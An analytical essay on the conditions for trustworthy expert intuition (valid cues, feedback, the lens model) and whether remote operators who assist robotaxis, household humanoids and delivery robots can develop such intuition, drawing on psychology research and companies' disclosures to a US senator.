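# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether remote operators of robots can acquire it

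## Expert intuition and the remote operator's job

Expert intuition is fast judgment based on recognising patterns learned through experience rather than on deliberate reasoning. A chess master uses it to see a strong move at a glance, and a nurse uses it to tell that a baby is ill before the blood test comes back. Psychologists have studied for decades when such judgments can be trusted, since people also make many quick, confident judgments that are wrong.

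A remote operator is a person at a distance who helps a robot that has failed, stopped or sent a request for help. The job exists because robots now do much, but not all, of their work alone. Robotaxis (taxis with no driver on board) get stuck behind double-parked vans, delivery robots run into blocked ramps, and household robots face chores that their software can't yet manage. Resolving situations that a robot can't resolve on its own is called fallback work. Robotaxi operators tend to do this work in short bursts, looking briefly through one car's sensors and making a decision before switching to another car. Someone working like that relies heavily on first impressions. Whether those impressions can become as dependable as the nurse's is an open question, and the answer depends on how intuition works and what the job consists of.

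### Intuition as recognition

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had spent much of his career looking for ways to get executives to rely on it, while Kahneman had spent his running experiments in which intuitive judgment commonly failed. In 2009 they reported that they agreed most of the time. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, traces the idea of expert intuition back to chess.

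Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players in the 1940s, found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon described this as a perceptual skill. They estimated that after about a decade of serious play, a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Recognising these patterns lets the master find a good move without calculating every possible continuation.

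Simon later turned this into a definition of intuition, which Kahneman and Klein both endorse. The situation provides a cue, meaning anything observable that could indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, an expert's hunch is the same sort of event as noticing that a friend looks tired, or as a small child telling a dog from a cat without being able to list the features that separate them. People can only recognise what they have had the chance to learn, which is why Kahneman and Klein make skilled intuition depend on valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them.

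Klein's own evidence came from fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a burning building. He and two colleagues wanted to know how commanders made good decisions without time to draw up and compare a set of options. They found that commanders usually came up with a single option, which was all they needed, rather than narrowing the choice to two, as the researchers had guessed.

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a fire commander recognizes a fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible course of action comes to mind with that recognition. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If the imagined version works, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to amend it, and moves to the next most plausible option only if no easy amendment will do, testing that option in the same way. The commander never compares two plans side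 by side. The model is only partly about intuition, because although the option comes to mind automatically, testing it takes deliberate, effortful thinking.

Researchers have since found the same pattern among system designers, military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations. This is decent evidence of how experienced people decide, but weaker evidence of how often they are right. Studies in this tradition usually choose experts by their colleagues' opinion and a record of success, and seldom by measured accuracy.

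Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are a better example because their judgments could eventually be checked against laboratory results. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. The researchers pieced together the cues by taking them back through specific incidents, one at a time. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and developed a course to teach newcomers the cues.

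A remote operator might likewise be good at the job and unable to explain why. An operator with no skill may be just as unable to explain their decisions, so the lack of an explanation isn't evidence either way. Patient interviewing is the more useful precedent, because it identified the cues people used and put them in a form others could learn.

### From answering a question to taking the controls

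Remote operators have varying degrees of control over a robot. In remote assistance, the operator gives answers, approvals or suggested paths, while the robot controls its own movement. In remote driving, or teleoperation, the operator controls the movement directly.

The fullest general description of the remote operator's job for road vehicles comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation whose staff collected data at two operations centres. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) sort remote assistance by who has to come up with the answer. Suppose a van has double-parked in front of a robotaxi. In what they call an approval, the software proposes one or more ways round, and the operator confirms or picks one. In an input, the operator draws the route. Likewise, the operator may confirm the software's label for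 an object in the road or have to supply one. They call it a request when the operator starts the exchange, for instance by telling a car to come to a safe stop.

Whether an operator approves a path or draws one matters for intuition. Approving a path is much like answering a multiple-choice question, since people can often recognize a good option they could not have thought of themselves. Drawing a path is closer to what the fireground commander does, because the operator has to come up with the option from memory.

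Most of what the public knows about how individual companies use remote operators comes from one inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator, sent fourteen questions about remote operators to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and all but Tesla said their operators do not drive the vehicles. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the work of operators for Aurora's trucks to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, saying that a dispatcher follows a whole journey and its own agents do not.

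These companies were describing themselves to a critic, and they all said that the software stays in charge. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, thinks this understates the operators' role. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he points out that a person who decides whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, or whether a traffic light is red, is doing part of the driving. He would divide the work into roles, including driver, supervisor, decider and responder, according to what each contributes to safety.

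A real incident supports Koopman. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office produced from the inquiry, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Waymo's software can reject bad advice but did not in this case, so an operator who only answers questions can still determine what a car does near children.

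### One request at Waymo

Waymo gave Markey the most detailed account of a single request for help, in its letter of 17 February 2026. When a car comes upon something ambiguous, the driving software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently go ahead without help. Nobody has been watching the car before then, because Waymo's agents wait for requests and do not monitor vehicles.

The system assigns the request to an available agent who has passed the certification test for that type of request. The median one-way delay between the car and the agent is about 150 milliseconds when the agent is in the United States and about 250 milliseconds when the agent is abroad (roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines). The agent assesses the situation and sends back information or a suggested path. The whole exchange takes seconds on average.

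The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases its software resolves the question before the agent answers. If the advice arrives in time, the software checks it against current conditions before using or rejecting it. Waymo describes a case in which a car did not follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

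After that, the agent returns to what Waymo calls the work assignment pool, and the next request comes from another vehicle. It may be trivial, such as checking whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning. Agents also suggest ways around obstacles. A separate, more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, towing and dealings with the police.

Waymo has few remote agents for the size of its fleet. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The ratio may well have changed since. By late September, Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles.

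A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had already left Waymo with too few remote agents to answer its cars promptly. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent for confirmation first and wait for the reply. According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the state's utilities regulator, requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions until an answer came. The company suspended its service within the hour. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though not all were related to traffic lights.

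None of those confirmations required much expertise, since anyone who drives can see that a light is out. A fair amount of fallback work is probably like this, and relies on ordinary perception that operators already have on their first day.

Operators who take cases from a queue also lack context. A fire commander sees a fire develop, but an operator from the pool joins a situation partway through, without having seen the previous minute, and leaves before it is over. Rudin and colleagues describe an alternative in which each operator keeps track of a fixed set of vehicles throughout. This preserves the context, but an operator whose vehicles are quiet is then unavailable to help with a busier group.

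### Direct control at Tesla

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and its operators have more control over the car than Waymo's. Tesla told Markey in a letter of 26 March that operators may change a car's path or send it single commands, such as a short, slow nudge forwards or backwards. If everything else has failed, they may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

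Tesla describes taking the controls remotely as a last resort for rare cases. If so, operators do it seldom, and only after the familiar remedies have failed, so it may be the part of the job in which they have the least live practice.

Waymo's nearest equivalent is narrower still. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with its steering at a fixed angle, to move it from a high-speed lane onto the shoulder. As of February, no agent had used the tool outside training. There is little need for the tool at present because Waymo paused freeway rides in every market in November 2026, after California barred its cars from freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Both companies have operators practise on simulated events and audit a sample of their decisions.

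### Robots in homes and on pavements

Owners of NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, can book a 1X employee to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that these employees wear virtual-reality headsets and control the robot directly during hours the owner has chosen.

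The NEO operator's job is very different from that of Waymo's remote staff. The NEO operator works by appointment, stays for the whole task and controls the robot's movements. If a glass slips, the operator presumably sees it happen. The skill is largely in handling objects through a machine, which is closer to driving than to answering questions about a self-driving car's driving.

It is hard to tell how much of this work will last. In January, 1X (2026) announced software that it says lets NEO attempt tasks with new objects and in new places. A month later, Merritt (2026) found that NEO still needed help, in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot on sale that worked under an operator in a headset. 1X had not specified which functions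 would be fully autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

Delivery robots fall somewhere in between. Serve Robotics had about 2,050 of them on pavements in 44 American cities at the end of March, according to *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026). A supervisor might advise a robot, take control of it, phone the restaurant or the customer, redirect the trip, or send someone to free a stuck machine, according to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*. The article adds that the public record doesn't show how often any of these happens or how many robots each supervisor covers. In a filing for investors, Serve Robotics names safety incidents arising from human supervision as a business risk. Much of the judgment in this job would concern people and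 premises, and a supervisor could learn patterns there too, such as that a certain restaurant always answers the phone late.

### What it would mean to recognise a failure

Simon's definition gives "recognising a failure" a fairly exact meaning in this job. The operator would know from a look at the scene what kind of trouble the robot is in, what will happen next and which response will work.

When a robotaxi stops behind a van, the remote operator has to work out why the van has stopped. If its rear doors are open and the driver's seat is empty, the van is making a delivery and will stay there for some minutes, so the taxi should go round. If its brake lights are on and there is a line of cars in front of it, the van is in a queue that will move shortly, and a taxi that pulls out to pass may meet oncoming traffic at a junction. An operator who registers only "obstacle ahead" will treat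 the two cases alike. A warehouse arm that keeps dropping a parcel poses a similar problem. If the grip was badly placed, another attempt may work, but if the bag has torn, trying again will spill more of the contents.

The fireground commander does all of this when judging how flames will spread, whether the house is about to collapse and when to call for support. Remote operators have less time for the second half of Klein's model, the mental test. When they must answer within seconds, they have time to think of one option and perhaps test it hurriedly.

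Waymo's agents also come in at a later stage than the nurse did. She noticed for herself that something was wrong with a baby who had not yet tested positive. At Waymo, the software detects trouble and requests help, so an agent never sees a car that was in trouble but sent no request. The agent can only notice that a request overlooks the real problem, for example when it concerns a clear path around a bus that is letting children off.

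Nobody outside the companies can work out how much practice remote operators get. Markey asked how often vehicles call on them, and all seven companies declined to tell him. Waymo classed the figures as trade secrets and argued that a raw count would be a poor measure of its software, since cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting. Both points are reasonable, but a count of only the requests that people answered, broken down by type, would avoid Waymo's problem with raw counts. Motional came closest to providing this. It reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now, but it did not give the total number of interactions.

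## The argument that skilled intuition needs valid cues and feedback

How much practice remote operators get matters because Kahneman and Klein hold that nobody acquires reliable intuition without it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled intuition is recognition, as Simon defined it.
2. Recognition gives right answers only where the cues are valid, meaning that they have a strong and stable relation to what is happening or what will happen next.
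3. People have to learn those cues, which takes prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.
4. So where the cues are not valid, or where a person has had no proper chance to learn them, an intuition that turns out right is right by luck.

Validity is a property of the setting. A burning building very likely gives early signs that it is about to collapse, whether or not any commander has noticed them. Share prices are different because if public information showed that a share was going to rise, traders would already have bought it and raised its price.

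People have intuitions about nearly everything, whether or not they are skilled, which helps explain the talk of luck. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading is a fairly weak predictor of later grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. People have swapped a hard question for an easy one without noticing, and the answer comes to mind as readily as a good move does to a chess master.

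### What each side had seen

Kahneman came to the question from studying heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the errors they lead to. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. In 1969 he and Amos Tversky asked a group of statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample various studies needed. Their intuitive answers were poor, even though they knew the rules for calculating sample size.

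Klein belongs to the school of naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. His examples were the fire commanders and the neonatal nurses, but the school has also studied failures. It took shape at a meeting of 30 researchers in 1989, the year after the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced cruisers, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner.

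The two camps disagreed partly because they judged professionals by different standards. Klein's colleagues compare professionals with the best people in their field, while Kahneman's compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula, so both camps could be right about the same person.

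The two sides had also studied different jobs. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that researchers on decision making mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists studied fields like physics. Once the two sides asked what kind of setting each expert worked in, most of the contradiction went away. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgment exists but emerges only under conditions one can specify.

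Kahneman and Klein still differ over situations of intermediate validity. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth considering. Kahneman was warier of intuition, especially on problems that are unique or nearly so. A remote operator's hardest cases are like this, so the two might well disagree about them.

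### Clinicians against formulas

The oldest evidence is the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had and still did better in almost every case. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts how Meehl then defended the comparison against many objections.

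Lewis Goldberg found that inconsistency is one reason people do worse than formulas. In a study published in 1970, 29 clinicians judged from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated the weight each clinician seemed to give each score, then applied those weights mechanically to new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same scores.

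Psychologists in the tradition of Egon Brunswik express this as a multiplication. Leaving aside a term for whatever a simple weighting of cues fails to capture, it is:

accuracy = predictability × knowledge × consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes, and it is the product of three factors. Predictability is how well the best possible weighting of the cues would do, knowledge is how closely the person's own weighting matches the best one, and consistency is how steadily the person applies it. None of these can exceed 1. If a clinician has 0.9 for knowledge and 0.7 for consistency on a task with a predictability of 0.6, the clinician's accuracy is about 0.38. A formula that applies the clinician's own weighting every time raises consistency to 1 and accuracy to 0.54. Further training could not raise the clinician's accuracy above 0.6, which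 is why Larrick and Feiler treat predictability as a separate limit on expertise.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas were better in 63 of the 136 studies, clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas had a modest advantage of about 10%. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so the figure of 63 studies (46%) is near the top of the range.

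Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at judgment, because the tasks were generally noisy or very complex and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies also gave no evidence that clinicians had missed some highly valid cue that a formula had found. When cues are weak, a formula has an advantage because it is better at detecting them and uses them every time.

Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a setting of fairly high validity, yet diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders was among the tasks on which formulas had their largest advantages. Validity probably varies from task to task within a profession. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, argue for assessing expertise by the specific tasks that experts have to perform.

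### Tetlock's political forecasters

Kahneman and Klein use long-term political forecasting as an example of a task with effectively no valid cues. They rely on a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Kahneman and Klein say that these experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and infer that the task is impossible. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

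Tetlock's results don't support such a strong conclusion. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the experts barely beat random guessing but did much better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates. The experts did worse than a simple rule that recent trends will continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. No model can reliably beat guessing where there is no pattern to find, so the setting must have contained some valid cues, even if the experts used them poorly.

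Random guessing may also have been too harsh a benchmark. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock's sample was severely selected. As Collins explains it, the questions were hard and offered only a few possible answers, which helped the random guesser. Experts might have done better on easier questions. Collins replies that the fair comparison is with the simple trend-following rule, which also beat the experts.

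Tetlock himself rejects the conclusion that all of politics is impossible to predict. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge that their samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude. They also note that the original study had no data on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile. Politics therefore looks like a low-validity setting, though some parts of it are more predictable than others.

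### Professions with and without expertise

Shanteau compared whole professions. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some of their tasks but not others.

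Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups. Performance was better where outcomes were predictable, tasks were repetitive and feedback was available. It was also better where people judged things rather than behaviour, where the material did not change, and where they could break a problem into parts.

These lists fit Kahneman and Klein's argument well but can't prove it. The favourable features tend to occur together. A grain inspector repeatedly handles physical material that doesn't change, so we can't tell which feature is responsible for the inspector's success. Test pilots are on the list of good performers even though almost everything in a test flight changes. Shanteau also associates good performance with agreement among experts and common use of decision aids, but both could be results of expertise as much as causes of it.

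The same difficulty affects the comparison between weather forecasters and political ones. Larrick and Feiler describe weather forecasters as remarkably accurate, because when the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time. They have reliable cues and find out within a day whether they were right. A political forecaster has neither advantage, and a clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) likewise lists several possible causes of low competence in a profession, including poor feedback and outcomes that are hard to measure. The evidence is therefore stronger for reliable cues and feedback together than for either alone.

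### Whether the argument is circular

Kahneman and Klein define valid cues by their relation to later events, without reference to experts. Their claim that experts succeed only where cues are valid is therefore not circular, as it would be if experts' success were the only sign of valid cues. They are less careful when they apply the definition. For share prices, they have an independent reason to expect no valid cues, which is that traders will already have used them. For politics, they infer from experts' failure that there is nothing to learn, and the success of the statistical models shows how that inference can go wrong.

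Researchers can do better by asking how predictable a task is and whether that explains how well people do it. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) did this for forecasts of temperature and precipitation. A task's predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate the forecasts were, and accuracy generally varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. The forecasters did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a linear regression.

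If a formula can predict outcomes from a set of cues, the cues are valid. But a formula's failure doesn't show that there are no valid cues, because the researchers may have left out the right ones. Some of the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses used weren't in the medical literature, so nobody could have included them in a formula before Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed the nurses. Anyone who tests whether robot failures have recognisable signs will face the same problem.

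### Whether both conditions are necessary, or enough

Skilled intuition requires valid cues almost by definition. Someone may call several coin flips correctly, but they can't learn anything from doing so, and the run won't last.

Personal feedback is less strictly necessary because, as Larrick and Feiler point out, people can learn from outcomes that others have seen. People can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating one, and medical students learn from the results of thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. Fire commanders also learn a good deal by discussing and imagining fires. But someone must have seen the outcomes, and learners still need to practise applying what they have been told. An operator might not need to see how every case ended, provided that somebody does and passes the lesson on.

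The amount of practice needed also varies a great deal. The usual estimate for a chess master is 10,000 hours, though some players have become grandmasters after about 3,000. A child needs far fewer than a thousand examples to learn to tell dogs from cats.

Kahneman and Klein seem too optimistic when they write that, with valid cues and good feedback, skill will eventually develop in people with sufficient talent. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study of blackjack dealers by Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren. The dealers saw thousands of hands every working week, yet were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up. Wagenaar and Keren's explanation was that the dealers had little motivation to pay attention to the results. Kahneman and Klein themselves describe a similar case, in which baseball scouts had ample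 opportunity to learn which players would succeed but often gave too much weight to a player's looks and too little to things that mattered.

Larrick and Feiler note that people also stop improving with practice if their cases are never challenging, as a tennis player would after 10,000 hours against beginners. A remote operator who spends most shifts approving easy paths around parked vans could gain a lot of experience but learn little that helps with harder cases.

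Wright and colleagues use the word "learnability" for the conditions that allow people to learn to judge probabilities well, including background data and outcome feedback. They also reviewed nine studies comparing how experts and the public judge the risks of hazardous events, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Part of the reason may be that assessors seldom get prompt feedback on many of these hazards.

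Validity is a matter of degree. In the multiplication above, accuracy falls steadily as predictability falls. Experts may be most useful when validity is moderate. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* proposes that experts' lead over novices is greatest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. In an experiment with a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more diagnostic pieces of information than novices and made more accurate judgments.

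Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms also outperform people where validity is very high, because people's attention occasionally lapses. They give the example of automatic transport systems in airports. If robots follow the same pattern, their software will tend to take over the most predictable situations and leave operators with those where the cues are weaker or harder to find.

### What poker shows

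A setting can have valid cues and still be highly uncertain. In poker, a good player can make the right bet and lose the hand, but the cards and the other players' behaviour give information about which bets are favourable. Kahneman and Klein therefore count poker as a high-validity environment. Skill in such an environment shows in a better success rate over many attempts.

This is convincing about the cues, but it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the demand for unequivocal feedback, because winning one hand is very weak evidence that the bet was wise. Suppose a certain kind of bet wins 60% of the time and a player wants to know whether it is better than a coin toss. Over 100 tries, a coin toss would win about 50 times, give or take 5, so 60 wins would begin to look like more than chance. Three wins in five tries would be almost no evidence. Poker players can play enough hands to overcome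 this problem. People need to see more cases when outcomes are more uncertain, and a remote operator may not meet a given kind of rare failure even five times.

Kahneman and Klein's other example of a valid but uncertain environment is warfare. War may well have valid cues, but few commanders fight enough similar battles to learn them from experience. A setting can therefore have high validity and still give most people in it too little chance to become skilled.

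### Whether recognition is enough

Some accounts of expertise give more weight to understanding than Simon's definition does. Larrick and Feiler argue that experts know about causes as well as familiar patterns. Expert firefighters think about what produced a fire and what may follow, while novices think more about features such as colour and heat. Kidney specialists draw on basic science more than medical students do when facing a complex set of symptoms. This kind of knowledge would help an operator whose robot has failed in an unfamiliar way, because the operator may still recognise the cause.

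Deliberate thinking also seems to help where cues are weak. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study led by Tetlock and others, asked people to predict world events, mostly less than a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the best forecasters spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams.

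Deliberation doesn't always help, however. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, some after reading a list of every feature visible in the photograph. The list made residents more accurate, presumably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. But it made dermatologists and family doctors less accurate, apparently because they already knew what to look at and what to ignore.

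Klein's model is compatible with both findings because it combines recognition with a deliberate mental test. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that people should never simply act on a gut feeling, but should treat it as important data and evaluate it deliberately. Kahneman acknowledged that people do have to follow their intuition under time pressure. The critics are therefore right that recognition is only part of expert decision making, but this barely weakens an argument about where good first impressions come from. It does mean that someone without relevant intuition may still reason their way to the right answer if there is time.

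### The argument applied to remote operators

The argument's conclusion about luck should be softened before it is extended to remote operators. Kahneman and Klein accept that mental shortcuts are often useful, so an unskilled intuition can be right more often than chance. Operators also bring skills from elsewhere, such as knowing from years of driving how queues form and how cyclists behave. How much this helps is uncertain, since Larrick and Feiler report little transfer of expertise between domains, and even experienced city drivers aren't ready for a motor race. Knowing how traffic behaves may help an operator much more in judging the street than in working out why the robot's software has misread it.

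With that change, the argument about remote operators is:

1. An operator who reliably judges a failure well at a glance does so by recognising it as a kind of failure that he or she has learned.
2. This is possible only if what reaches the operator through the robot's sensors contains valid cues to what has gone wrong and to which response will work.
3. The operator must have learned those cues, either from many similar cases with prompt and clear outcomes, or from other people's cases followed by practice.
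4. The hardest failures are rare and varied, and operators seldom find out clearly how they ended.
5. So operators' quick judgments about the hardest failures deserve less trust than the nurse's judgment about a sick baby.

The fourth premise is about the remote operator's job, so studies of nurses or chess players cannot establish it. Even if it is true of live work, the conclusion does not follow if companies can supply the missing practice another way. Failures that look quite different may also share a few signs. If so, an operator could have seen those signs many times before first meeting a particular failure.

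## Whether robot failures give signs that can be learned

An operator can learn to recognise a failure only if the picture the robot sends contains valid cues. Egon Brunswik's lens model, the source of the multiplication that describes clinicians' accuracy, can also be used to measure how strongly each cue relates to an outcome.

### The lens model

Brunswik pictured cues as a lens between a person and something the person can't observe directly. For example, a remote operator who has to estimate how long a van will stay stopped in front of a robotaxi can see whether the van's rear doors are open, whether anyone is in the driver's seat and whether there is a queue ahead. The validity of each cue is its correlation with how long vans actually stay. It is probably high for an empty driver's seat and zero for the van's colour.

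To apply the model, a researcher collects many such cases and fits two formulas, each of which gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. One formula predicts how long the vans stayed. The other predicts what the operator estimated. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain how the two combine in the lens model equation:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

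All five symbols are correlations, and four of them appeared in the multiplication. Accuracy is r_a. Predictability (R_e) is how closely the vans' real times follow the formula fitted to them, and consistency (R_s) is how closely the operator's estimates follow the formula fitted to those estimates. Knowledge (G) is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. The new term, C, is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, which is above zero if the operator picks up something real that the formulas miss.

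The square roots measure how much the formulas leave unexplained about the vans and the operator. When C is zero, the second term is zero, so only the product in the first term remains.

An operator might weight the cues well (G = 0.9), be fairly consistent (R_s = 0.8) and notice nothing that the formulas miss (C = 0). With the same skill, that operator's accuracy would be about 0.65 when the cues predict the outcome well (R_e = 0.9), but only about 0.22 when they predict it poorly (R_e = 0.3). Even someone who used the poorly predictive cues perfectly could not get above 0.3.

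That ceiling only holds for the cues on the researcher's list, added together as in the formula. Suppose the operator also notices something unlisted, such as the van's driver walking back with an empty trolley, and that such observations bring C to 0.2. Accuracy then rises from 0.22 to 0.33 where the listed cues are poor, but only from 0.65 to 0.70 where they are good, because there is less left to discover. A low R_e therefore doesn't prove that an outcome is unpredictable.

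### How well people use cues

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model results from 259 settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Accuracy averaged 0.55. Predictability, match and consistency each averaged about 0.8, while C averaged only 0.05. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 settings from 86 papers.

Judgments were less accurate in noisy settings, but people used the cues about equally well whether the cues were good or bad. Predictability had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy, but almost none with match or consistency. In field studies, however, predictability and consistency had a correlation of 0.52. People who work in noisy real settings may therefore judge less accurately both because the cues are weak and because they apply them less steadily.

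People matched the environment less well when there were more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 with two or three), and a remote operator viewing a street scene has far more than three. However, in the settings with many cues, people were more accurate when they had to find the cues themselves, as an operator watching a video feed must, than when researchers supplied the values. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that people who look for themselves use information that researchers left out.

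Experts were no more accurate than novices overall. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own weighting more consistently than novices did, but that their weighting was no better. I would be cautious about this comparison because the two groups mostly faced different tasks.

 Where experts took part, C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts knew things the formulas didn't capture.

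Practice raised accuracy by 0.18 over an average of about 100 trials. People's use of the cues improved most when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome, and there was no evidence that learning the outcomes alone made a difference. This counts somewhat against the view that people mostly learn from outcomes, though 100 trials is far less practice than people get in years on the job. It also suggests that if researchers could establish which signs precede robot failures, companies should teach those signs to operators directly.

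The average predictability of 0.79 is weak evidence about robots, since researchers can only run a lens study where they can measure both the cues and the outcome. Predictability can also vary a great deal within one job. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and precipitation more successfully than hail. But hail is also rarer, so the comparison doesn't show whether forecasters do worse because the cues are weak or because they get less practice.

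Good cues may also come from software. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* attributes the accuracy of temperature and precipitation forecasts partly to high-quality information and partly to guidance from a computer model. Remote operators could have similar guidance if software can detect when a robot is about to fail.

### Signs that software can find

Most recent work on this concerns robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers train a second, much smaller program to monitor the model and raise an alarm when an attempt is going wrong. If its alarms are more accurate than chance, the data it reads must contain valid cues.

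Some detectors read the model's internal state, which a person watching the robot has no access to. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that learns from many attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure, without anyone marking when the trouble began.

Other detectors use the movements the robot plans. The robot's model typically plans a short run of movements, carries out part of it and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each plan disagreed with the one before it and how large the planned movements were. A robot that keeps revising its plan or makes oversized corrections is more likely to be failing.

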